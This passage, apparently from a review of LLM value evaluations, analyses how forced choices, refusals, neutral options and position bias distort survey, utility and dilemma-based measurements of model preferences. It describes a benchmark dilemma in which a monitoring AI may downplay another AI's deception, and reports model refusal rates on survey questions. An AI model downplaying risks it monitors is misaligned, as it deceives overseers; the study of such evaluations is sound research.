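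Between 4.75% and 7% of the free-text replies for Germany and the US took no position that GPT-4o could place on a scale, mostly on questions about God and abortion. There were no such replies for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues labelled these replies "0", although the scales start at 1. If a country's answer were 8 out of 10, treating the zero as a number would take almost a full point off the model's score, while leaving the question out would take nothing off.

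They read the non-answers as a sign that the models had captured the individualism of German and American society. As support, they note that prompts about the Philippines, which is culturally closer to Bangladesh, produced none either. But this pattern covers only four countries, and the models may instead have learned to avoid these topics when speaking as a Westerner.

### Step by step, and one answer or many

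Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models' answers with national averages without giving the models personas. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a number "and nothing else", and the other asked for a step-by-step justification followed by the number. He ran both with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

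To measure the distance from a country, he converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's mean answer and the country's. These are the distances from the US for English prompts:

| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
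| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the US and the UK is 0.009, and between the US and Iran 0.046. Depending on the prompt and the decoding, Mistral's answers are either closer to the American average than Iran's are or four times as far from it as Iran's. Khan and Casper (2025) warn in *Randomness, Not Representation* that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of cultural alignment. Anyone who ran only one of these setups could produce such a picture by accident.

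Sampling brought every model closer to the US with both prompts, though only barely for EuroLLM with step-by-step answers. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 1 on a four-point scale 60% of the time and 4 the other 40%. Its sampled answers average 2.2, close to a national average of 2.3, but greedy decoding returns only 1. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the squared difference from the national average is 0.001 for sampling and 0.188 for greedy decoding. Libovický found that this measure needed about 100 samples to settle, whereas most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

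Step-by-step answers had no consistent effect. With sampling, they helped three models but doubled EuroLLM's distance from the human survey data. With greedy decoding, they helped two models and hurt two. Libovický still recommends combining them with sampling, partly because that is closer to how people use chat models.

A model can match a country's average answers and still miss how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent and compared these correlations between models and countries. On his measure, the US differs from the other five countries by 0.78 to 0.95. Mistral's best setup differed from the US by 1.62, even though its distance on the averages was only 0.022. Its simulated respondents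 held opinions that were too consistent with one another.

### Dropping the questions that some models refuse

Both of these studies compared models on a fixed list of questions, which becomes difficult when some models refuse to answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, published in August 2026, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The researchers asked each question 20 times, prompting for a whole number on the survey's scale without restricting the output. They extracted the answers with their rule-based parser, which got 97.6% of 127 hand-checked replies right.

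The researchers recorded each model's most common answer to each question. For a scale with $R$ options, the alignment between a person and a model is $1 - d/R$, averaged over the questions, where $d$ is the distance between their answers. Eight questions had no usable answer from at least one model, so the researchers also calculated the scores without those questions.

| Model | Questions answered, of 53 | Refusal rate | Score on all questions | Score on the 45 shared questions |
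|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.8% | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 8.5% | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 19.5% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 1.7% | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 1.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 53 | 11.2% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 53 | 9.5% | 0.610 | 0.581 |
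| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |

A model that skips a question is presumably scored on its average over the rest, so skipping can raise or lower its score depending on how easy the question was. Scoring every model on the same 45 questions solves this problem. Here it moved GPT-5.2 from ninth place to seventh and left the top six in the same order.

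But the restriction also changes what the score measures. Most of the eight dropped questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were among those that human respondents skipped most often. The scores of the five entries that answered everything imply an average of about 0.77 on the dropped questions, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 on the others. (This is approximate, because people's missing answers also affect the averages.) Dropping the questions therefore removed some of these models' best matches with Europeans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed because it had never answered seven of the eight.

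The shared list also depends on which models are in the study. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers could have kept up to three of the eight questions, and every other model's score would have changed even though its replies were the same. Two studies that report scores "on commonly answered questions" may therefore have used different questions, and their scores aren't comparable unless both publish their lists.

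A high score can also reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, which the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both showed. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle scores 0.76 and one that always picks an end scores 0.60. The researchers calculated what a model that always picks the middle would score, and they acknowledge that this tendency could explain part of the two models' pattern.

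The shared list of 45 questions does not remove all refusals either. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning refused 11.4% of the time. A question stayed on the list if every model had answered it at least once in 20 attempts, so a model's "most common" answer may come from only a few replies.

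## Pairwise choices and the utilities fitted to them

The studies in the earlier sections scored each question separately. Researchers can also have a model make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and calculate from them how much it values each outcome. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They concluded that large models have coherent values and that some of these are alarming. For example, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These conclusions depend on a format that lets the model answer only "A" or "B".

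### From a letter to a utility

Each prompt describes two outcomes, asks which the model would prefer and ends with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." The researchers then swap the order of the outcomes and ask again. In most experiments they sample ten replies per prompt at temperature 1, which gives 20 replies per pair. If the model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ in 15 of the 20, the estimated probability that it prefers $x$ is 75%.

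With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They fitted a first set of utilities to a random selection of pairs, then concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They refitted the utilities after each batch.

The fit uses a random-utility model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies a little from one reply to the next. In the Thurstonian version that Mazeika and colleagues chose, the value of $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

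$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

The researchers report the mean $\mu_x$ as the utility of $x$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 0.5. Suppose $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, or 0.71, and the model should choose $x$ 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.25, the same gap in utility gives 92%.

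A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities matched the model's choice in comparisons left out of the fit. This accuracy rose with model size. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, but the largest models had fewer than 1%.

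The figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life needs a further step. The researchers fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of people saved, and calculated how many people from one country have the same utility as one person from another. Because $N$ enters as a logarithm, a moderate gap in utility becomes a large exchange rate. If $a$ is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 between their single-life utilities means ten lives for one.

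### Replies that are neither A nor B

A model might also reply that it can't choose between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues don't state in their paper how they counted such replies. There were probably some, because their list of models includes three Llama 2 chat models, which gave valid answers to fewer than half of the Political Compass statements until Röttger and colleagues told them to choose. Mazeika and colleagues do state that they published no exchange rate for entities whose curve fitted badly, and that they left models without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis of how models weigh present against future money.

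Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and do say how they handled unreadable replies. They counted each one as half a vote for each option, equivalent to scoring it at the midpoint. The original study may have used a different rule.

If a model refuses 14 of 20 times and chooses $x$ the other six, counting each refusal as half a vote for each outcome gives $x$ a share of (6 + 7)/20, or 65%. Dropping the refusals would give 100%. If the model refuses all 20 times, half votes produce an even split, and the fitted utilities will tend to put the two outcomes at the same value, so a model that refuses to weigh one life against another looks as if it had judged them equal.

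### The model that always answers "A"

Some models name the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. The table shows how this and four other kinds of behaviour translate into a preference when refusals count as half votes.

| What the model does | Chooses $x$ when it is option A | Chooses $x$ when it is option B | Recorded preference for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses $x$ | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
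| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Picks at random | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about 50% |
| Always refuses | 5 half-vote points | 5 half-vote points | 50% |
| Prefers $x$ but leans towards "A" | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 65% |

Without averaging, the second model would seem to firmly prefer whichever option came first. But the second, third and fourth rows look the same after averaging. The two middle columns distinguish random picking from always answering "A", so publishing the counts for each order preserves information that averaging removes.

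Mazeika and colleagues found that even the best models they tested behaved like the second row in some comparisons. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They argue that defaulting to one letter is how a model expresses indifference when the format has no neutral option. If so, an even split is the correct score for these comparisons.

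Their first piece of evidence is an example with money. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. So the model does respond to the outcomes, and it answers "A" in both orders only at the middle sum, where one would expect it to be indifferent.

The second piece of evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the average of both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. Mazeika and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models have learned to signal neutrality by choosing the same letter in both orders.

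### Indifference or position bias

The other explanation is that the model has a preference, but a habit of choosing a certain letter or position is stronger. All 43 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested had such a bias towards "A". To see what it would do to a preference, let $d$ be the strength of the model's preference for $x$ and $b$ the strength of its pull towards "A", and suppose they simply add up:

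$$P(\text{chooses } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d \pm b)}}$$

with a plus sign when $x$ is option A and a minus sign when it is option B. For a strong pull of $b = 5$, the results are as follows:

| Preference $d$ | Chooses $x$ if there were no bias | $x$ is option A | $x$ is option B | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.9% | 4.7% | 52.3% |
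| 5 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The second row describes a model that would choose $x$ almost nine times in ten if the letters had no influence. In the forced choice it nearly always answers "A", so averaging over the two orders makes it look practically indifferent. A strong enough preference overrides the letter, and the model chooses $x$ in both orders.

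The same thing happened with the car. A biased model that mildly preferred the car would answer "A" at $3,000, but would still choose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The example therefore rules out a model that ignores the outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference.

Reading "always A" as equal value has another problem. Suppose GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders when the choice is between $3,500 and the car. If that means indifference, then $3,000 and $3,500 are each worth the same as the car, and so the same as each other. But the model would presumably choose $3,500 over $3,000 every time. Giving the same letter in both orders is therefore better evidence that two outcomes are close in value than that they are equal, and a utility model can represent a small difference only if the recorded split isn't exactly 50–50.

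The held-out test doesn't separate the explanations either. If a model always answers "A" and researchers use only one order, the recorded winner is whichever outcome they listed first, and no set of utilities can predict that. Averaging the two orders removes this noise whether or not the model was using the letter to signal something, so the improvement shows only that the letter carried little information about the outcomes.

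The choice between the two explanations affects one of the main findings in *Utility Engineering*, that preferences become more complete as models grow. The paper measures completeness by how decisively a model chooses after both orders are averaged, so a strong position bias lowers the score. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the strongest bias in small ones. Small models might therefore score lower because they have fewer preferences, or because their bias toward certain answer letters hides the preferences they have.

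Researchers could test the placeholder explanation by taking the pairs in which a model always gives the same letter and asking about them in another format. If the model then calls the outcomes equal, that supports the explanation. If it consistently names one of them, it has a preference that the letter format missed.

### Adding "No preference"

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, renamed the options and placed the question after long passages of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. But every version had two options, so the tests can't show what the models would have done with a third.

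Khan and Casper tried this for the comparison of human lives. They gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from 11 countries in the exchange-rate experiment and asked whether it would rather save a person from one country or the other. One version had four answers, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B". The other added "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. This gave each country 60 ratings per version, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged.

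GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and Casper conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the format. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated something similar, writing that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities more than others if asked outright, and that only a large number of forced choices uncovers the difference. In their view, "No preference" could be the answer training has taught the model to give, and the forced choices could reveal a preference that this answer hides. Similarly, people who deny a prejudice sometimes show it in tests that don't ask about it directly.

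The two studies can be checked against each other. If an indifferent model answers a forced choice by always picking the same letter, then a model with no preference between nationalities should have given the same rating in both orders on the four-point scale, such as "Somewhat prefer Option A" each time. Every country would then have averaged 0.50, as on the five-point scale. Instead, the scores differed between countries. Either GPT-4o had preferences that its "No preference" answers concealed, or it was indifferent and the forced choice still produced a ranking. In the second case, averaging over both orders does not reliably turn indifference into an even split, and some of the fitted utilities describe preferences that the model doesn't have.

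The experiment can't settle which of these is right. It covers one model and one subject, and the model gave a rating on a four-point scale instead of choosing a letter as in the original. Khan and Casper also point out that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves. Most importantly, they always compared one life with one life, where "No preference" is an easy answer that few people would object to. The original experiment also varied the number of lives. If GPT-4o chose one Japanese person over five Americans with "No preference" available, the exchange rate would look much more like a real preference. If it chose the five, the ten-to-one rate would be hard to defend.

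### Rankings that survive a way out

A ranking can persist even when a neutral option is added. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied which sources models believe when two sources disagree. It showed 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, company or event that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. One table might come from a government registry and the other from a social media user. The model had to say which version was correct, A or B.

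They read the answer from the token probabilities and dealt with the letter bias in two ways. They presented the tables in both orders, and they subtracted the probability of "A" when the same tables had no sources:

$$\text{source preference} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{with sources}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{without sources})$$

A positive value means that the first table's source added more support than the second's. Across the models overall, government sources ranked highest, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users lowest.

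The researchers then added the option "Can't be answered", replaced the letters with numbers and repeated the test in all six combinations of table and answer order. Eleven of the 13 models produced the same ranking of sources as in the forced choice.

However, seven of the 13 models gave the option less than 4% of the probability on average, so the question had hardly changed for them. The other six gave it more, up to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B when the tables had no sources. Only two of the 13 rankings changed, so at least four of these six models kept theirs, and those rankings can't be a mere by-product of having to choose.

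GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time it was asked about nationalities, so its answers gave no ranking. When a model chooses that option only half the time, its other answers can still favour one side. Whether the answers produce a ranking depends partly on how often the model declines to choose, which depends on the subject. It is sensible to believe a date of birth because it comes from a government registry, but nationality is a poor reason to save someone's life. The source study concerns facts, so its result may not carry over to values. Other researchers have offered "equal" and "it depends" as options in rankings of values themselves.

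Rare use of a neutral option doesn't prove that a model has a preference either. Without sources, the two tables were equally plausible and "Can't be answered" was the sensible reply, yet most models seldom chose it. Many of them also had a strong position bias in this situation, which fits the idea that the letter a model gives can be a placeholder rather than a preference.

Schuster and colleagues lean towards the opposite view, that position bias hides preferences. They found that models with more position bias showed weaker source preferences, with a rank correlation of −0.4, so they consider their estimates conservative. Position bias could plausibly hide a preference, because a model that already gives "A" 99% of the probability without sources can add at most one percentage point when a good source supports A. But a correlation of this size among 13 models could be chance. It also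 fits the other explanation, since a model with weak source preferences may choose by position when it has little other basis for choosing.

### What the utilities predict

High held-out accuracy is the main argument for taking fitted utilities seriously. In their replication, Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 sets of utilities, one for each of seven models in each of four subject areas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the lowest accuracy for any set was 88.9%. Zhou and Ackerman sampled at temperature 0 and describe this as the original protocol, but Mazeika and colleagues, who ran the original study, report a temperature of 1. The difference probably matters little, since the original study found that mean utilities hardly changed with temperature.

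| Subject | Example of an outcome | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Religions | 1,000 Buddhists saved | 98.6% |
| Animals | 60 giant pandas saved | 93.7% |
| Countries | 60 people from Kenya saved | 93.4% |
| US policies | Phasing out coal power by 2030 | 92.1% |

Part of this accuracy comes from easy comparisons. The religious outcomes combine a faith with a number of people saved. In the published examples, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes save 1,000 people, and its three lowest save one person. A model that consistently chooses to save more people will be highly predictable here even if the faith has no effect on its choices, and the accuracy score doesn't show how much the faith matters. Policies have no such numbers, and their accuracy was the lowest, though still high at 92.1%.

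The held-out comparisons also use the same format as the fitted ones. They show that a model answers forced choices consistently, but it could do so even if it would choose "No preference" when offered that option. A stronger test would check whether the utilities predict something other than a choice between A and B.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models free-text questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities predict choices outside the two-letter format, although asking which painting to save still pushes the model to choose.

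Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities act as incentives. If they do, models should write better when a higher-ranked outcome is at stake. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said the text was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts without knowing which was which and decided by majority which was better.

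| Difference between the two prompts | Text expected to be better won | Significant results, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without a direct appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first row's result is compatible with chance, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. Larger gaps between the two utilities did not help either. Promising a highly ranked outcome worked no better than the ordinary competition prompt, and the models' reasoning mode made no difference in the essay task. The percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

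The promised outcome affected the models' writing, which suggests they took the sponsor's promise seriously. When winning would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor. This figure probably understates the effect, because Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before the comparison, and refusing to write is a stronger reaction than writing a worse essay.

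They conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a preference will motivate a model elsewhere, which is a narrower claim than saying the preferences don't exist. A model could consistently favour an outcome when choosing and still write every essay equally well, because nothing in its training linked the two. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice is much more like stating a preference than like improving a translation, so fitted utilities may predict what a model recommends without predicting how well it performs a task.

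## Value rankings when "equal" and "it depends" are allowed

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Researchers apply both terms to language models. To get a stated preference, they ask a model which of two values matters more, such as privacy or care, without describing a situation. To get a revealed preference, they give it a dilemma in which the two values conflict and record the action it picks. If the two rankings disagree, the model may not act on its stated values. But the response format could also cause the disagreement, because both questions usually allow only two answers.

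### Sixteen values, ranked twice

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, a procedure that ranks 16 values by a model's choices, and AIRiskDilemmas, the set of 3,000 dilemmas it uses. The values, which include truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, come from the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values that support each action.

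In one dilemma, the model monitors another AI system that may be deceiving people but also provides healthcare to vulnerable patients. It can downplay the risks, which supports care and protection, or report them accurately, which supports protection, professionalism and truthfulness. The prompt allows only "Action 1" or "Action 2" as an answer. If the model reports the risks, protection, professionalism and truthfulness each get a win, while care and protection each get a loss, so protection gets one of each.

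Chiu and colleagues convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In its standard form, a value with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a value with rating $R_B$ of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the contest its rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose truthfulness and care both start at 1,000 and $K$ is 32. Truthfulness wins, so it rises to 1,016 and care falls to 984. Care's expected score in the next contest is only 0.45. If it wins, it gains 17.5 points instead of 16 and moves just ahead, at 1,001.5 to 998.5. After all 3,000 dilemmas, the value with the highest rating gets rank 1 and the lowest gets rank 16.

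To get the stated ranking, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five questions about every pair of values, such as "Which is more important to uphold". They asked each question with the pair in both orders, for a total of 1,200 questions, and the model had to name one of the two values each time.

They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, it is

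$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. Here is an invented example with four values:

| Value | Stated rank | Revealed rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Care | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

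The correlation between the values each model ranked highly when asked and those it favored in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it and first in the dilemmas, and that difference alone lowers each correlation by 0.25. Two random rankings of 16 values typically have a correlation within about 0.26 of zero, so these results fit unrelated rankings better than opposite ones.

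Chiu and colleagues conclude that the revealed ranking is more useful than the stated one. They found it more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.762 for Claude's revealed ranking and 0.550 for its stated ranking, and 0.692 and 0.629 for GPT-4o's. But the stated figure measures agreement between five wordings, while the revealed figure measures agreement between five settings, such as healthcare and education, under a single wording. Better evidence comes from HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a significant correlation, when about one would be expected by chance. Forced answers to dilemmas therefore seem to be somewhat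 informative about behaviour elsewhere.

### Two more answers

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and two extra options, "equal" and "it depends". They tried three combinations of formats:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varied widely between models |
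| Four options | Two options | Markedly higher across models; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| Four options | Four options | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models often chose the new options. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "it depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still chose an action most of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often hide a model's indifference or uncertainty.

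They also compared the correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability that was available for 16 of the models. In the second combination, more capable models tended to have more similar stated and revealed rankings (rank correlation 0.58, p = 0.02). The linear correlation was weaker (0.42, p = 0.11), and neither of the other combinations showed a relationship. The rank correlation is suggestive, but it is the only clear result among six tests on a small sample.

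A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every response as choosing one side, choosing the other, "equal" or "it depends". The paper does not report checking these labels against human labels. When most responses are neutral, even a small error rate can distort the results. If 2,850 of 3,000 responses are neutral and the judge mislabels 2% of them as choices, it adds 57 false choices to the 150 real ones.

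### What is left after dropping the neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues removed all neutral responses before ranking the values. They calculated the stated ranking from each value's share of wins in the remaining comparisons, and the revealed ranking from Elo ratings. They argue that "it depends" is a valid answer to a moral question but doesn't show which value is preferred, and that keeping such answers would create too many ties.

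A simplified case in which each dilemma compares just one pair of values shows the effect of this rule. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so 3,000 dilemmas give 25 comparisons per pair. If 95% of the responses are neutral, only 150 comparisons remain. If those were spread randomly across the pairs, about 34 of the 120 pairs would have no comparisons. Each value would appear in about 19 comparisons instead of 375, and the standard error of its win rate would rise from 2.6 to 11.5 percentage points. If the true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, neighbouring values would be only two points apart, so much of the resulting order would be due to chance.

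The real dilemmas attach several values to each action, so 150 choices would produce more than 150 wins and losses. But wins and losses from the same choice aren't independent. If truthfulness and professionalism usually support the same action, professionalism also rises in the ranking whenever a model chooses that action for the sake of truthfulness.

Lost data may not fully explain correlations of zero or below. In the simplified case, a correlation of 0.7 would fall to about 0.45 if 95% of the responses were neutral, and to about 0.25 if 99% were. Some models would fall below zero by chance, but the average should stay positive. The dilemmas in which a model still chooses an action may also differ from the rest. For example, a model might choose only when the alternative is plainly dangerous, and those choices would be weak evidence of how it ranks creativity or cooperation. Comparing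 the models that mostly kept choosing with those that mostly stopped would help separate the two explanations.

Neutral responses don't have to be dropped. Like the unreadable replies in Zhou and Ackerman's replication, they can count as half a win for each side, in both Elo ratings and win rates. This can reverse the order of two values. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions, and two of them might have these invented results:

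| | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate, neutral dropped | Win rate, neutral as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 3 | 1 | 146 | 75.0% | 50.7% |
| Privacy | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60.0% | 56.7% |

Dropping the neutral answers ranks adaptability first, based on four comparisons, while counting each one as half a win ranks privacy first. Values that get only neutral answers would tie at 50%, but Spearman's correlation allows ties by giving tied values their average rank. If a model is always neutral, all 16 values tie, which correctly reflects its answers, and there is no ranking to correlate.

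Counting an answer as half a win for each value suits "equal" better than "it depends". A model that answers "it depends" might favour privacy in 80% of real situations and care in the rest, and neither coding rule would recover that split. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

### Truer preferences or easier comparisons

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 needs a different explanation, because only the abstract questions changed. The dilemmas still forced a choice, so the new stated ranking matched the model's choices better. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to filtering. When a model has no clear preference between two values, a forced answer may depend on the wording. Removing such answers leaves only the preferences that are strong enough to show up in the dilemmas.

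But the comparisons that remain may be the easy ones. Chiu and colleagues found that the leading models consistently ranked creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom in the dilemmas. If a model's stated ranking also put these three last and the other 13 values were in random order, the two rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.46. Models that mostly choose a value on questions like truthfulness against creativity could therefore reach a respectable correlation without showing any consistent preference between privacy and care.

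Dropping neutral answers also leaves the values with different sets of comparisons. The full set of questions pairs every value with every other value equally often, so win rates are comparable. After the drop, one value may have been compared only with values that are rarely chosen, and another only with values that are often chosen. Elo ratings adjust for this difference, but the win rates behind the stated ranking don't.

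The wording may have changed along with the options. Chiu and colleagues used questions such as "Which is a more important value to you". The four-option questions were about which value should generally take priority when the two are in tension, which is closer to the choice in a dilemma, and some also let the model add a sentence of reasoning. Unless the two-option version was worded the same way, part of the gain could come from better wording.

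The published responses would allow a more direct test. For each model, researchers could take the pairs for which it chose one of the two values when given four options, and recalculate the stated ranking from its forced answers to those pairs alone. If the correlation rises just as much, the gain comes from selecting the pairs, and the extra options served only to identify them. Researchers could also check the forced answers to the dropped pairs. If a model named the same value in both orders and all five wordings, it had a preference that its neutral answer did not show.

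Truer preferences and easier comparisons can both be part of the explanation. A ranking built from clear cases can be accurate for those cases but of little help with close conflicts, which AIRiskDilemmas was written to test.

### Free responses and instructions to follow a ranking

An "it depends" option lets a model avoid a choice, but the model still can't propose its own course of action. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) studied more open-ended conflicts in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. According to Mahajan and colleagues, they found that models shifted from "protective" values (roughly, preventing harm) to "personal" ones (roughly, the user's autonomy) when no longer limited to two fixed options.

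High neutrality leaves gaps in a model's value ranking because the model answers "it depends". A model that favours different values in free text than in forced choices presents a separate problem, because its ranking changes with the format. A forced choice between helping and refusing might make a model look more protective than it is in conversation, where it can help with part of a request or add a warning. In the Political Compass experiments, answers showed a similar one-way shift between closed and open formats, although that shift may have reflected a general tendency to agree or disagree.

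Mahajan and colleagues also tried using instructions to close the gap between the rankings. They put each model's own stated ranking, taken from the four-option questions, into its system prompt and told it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. Many others got worse, including all the Claude models. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Liu et al. found that such instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so 16 values may be too many for a model to follow.

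However, even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might not reach a correlation of 1. When it chose an action for its highest-ranked value, every other value listed for that action would also get a win. The model also doesn't see which values Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed and may identify different ones. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored its stated values.

### When the option changes the answers

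A model might choose "it depends" simply because it is on the list, so the neutrality rate may not measure only how often the model lacks a clear preference. The best evidence on this comes from tasks with correct answers, since value questions have none.

In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) gave small models multiple-choice science questions, then repeated them with "Cannot be determined" as a fifth option. Every question had an answer, so the new option was never right. Some of the models had been further trained on data in which 1% to 7% of the examples gave "unknown" as the answer to an ambiguous question about people.

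| Model (1.7 billion parameters) | Correct without the option | Correct with the option | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| 1% "unknown" examples | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 7% "unknown" examples | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |

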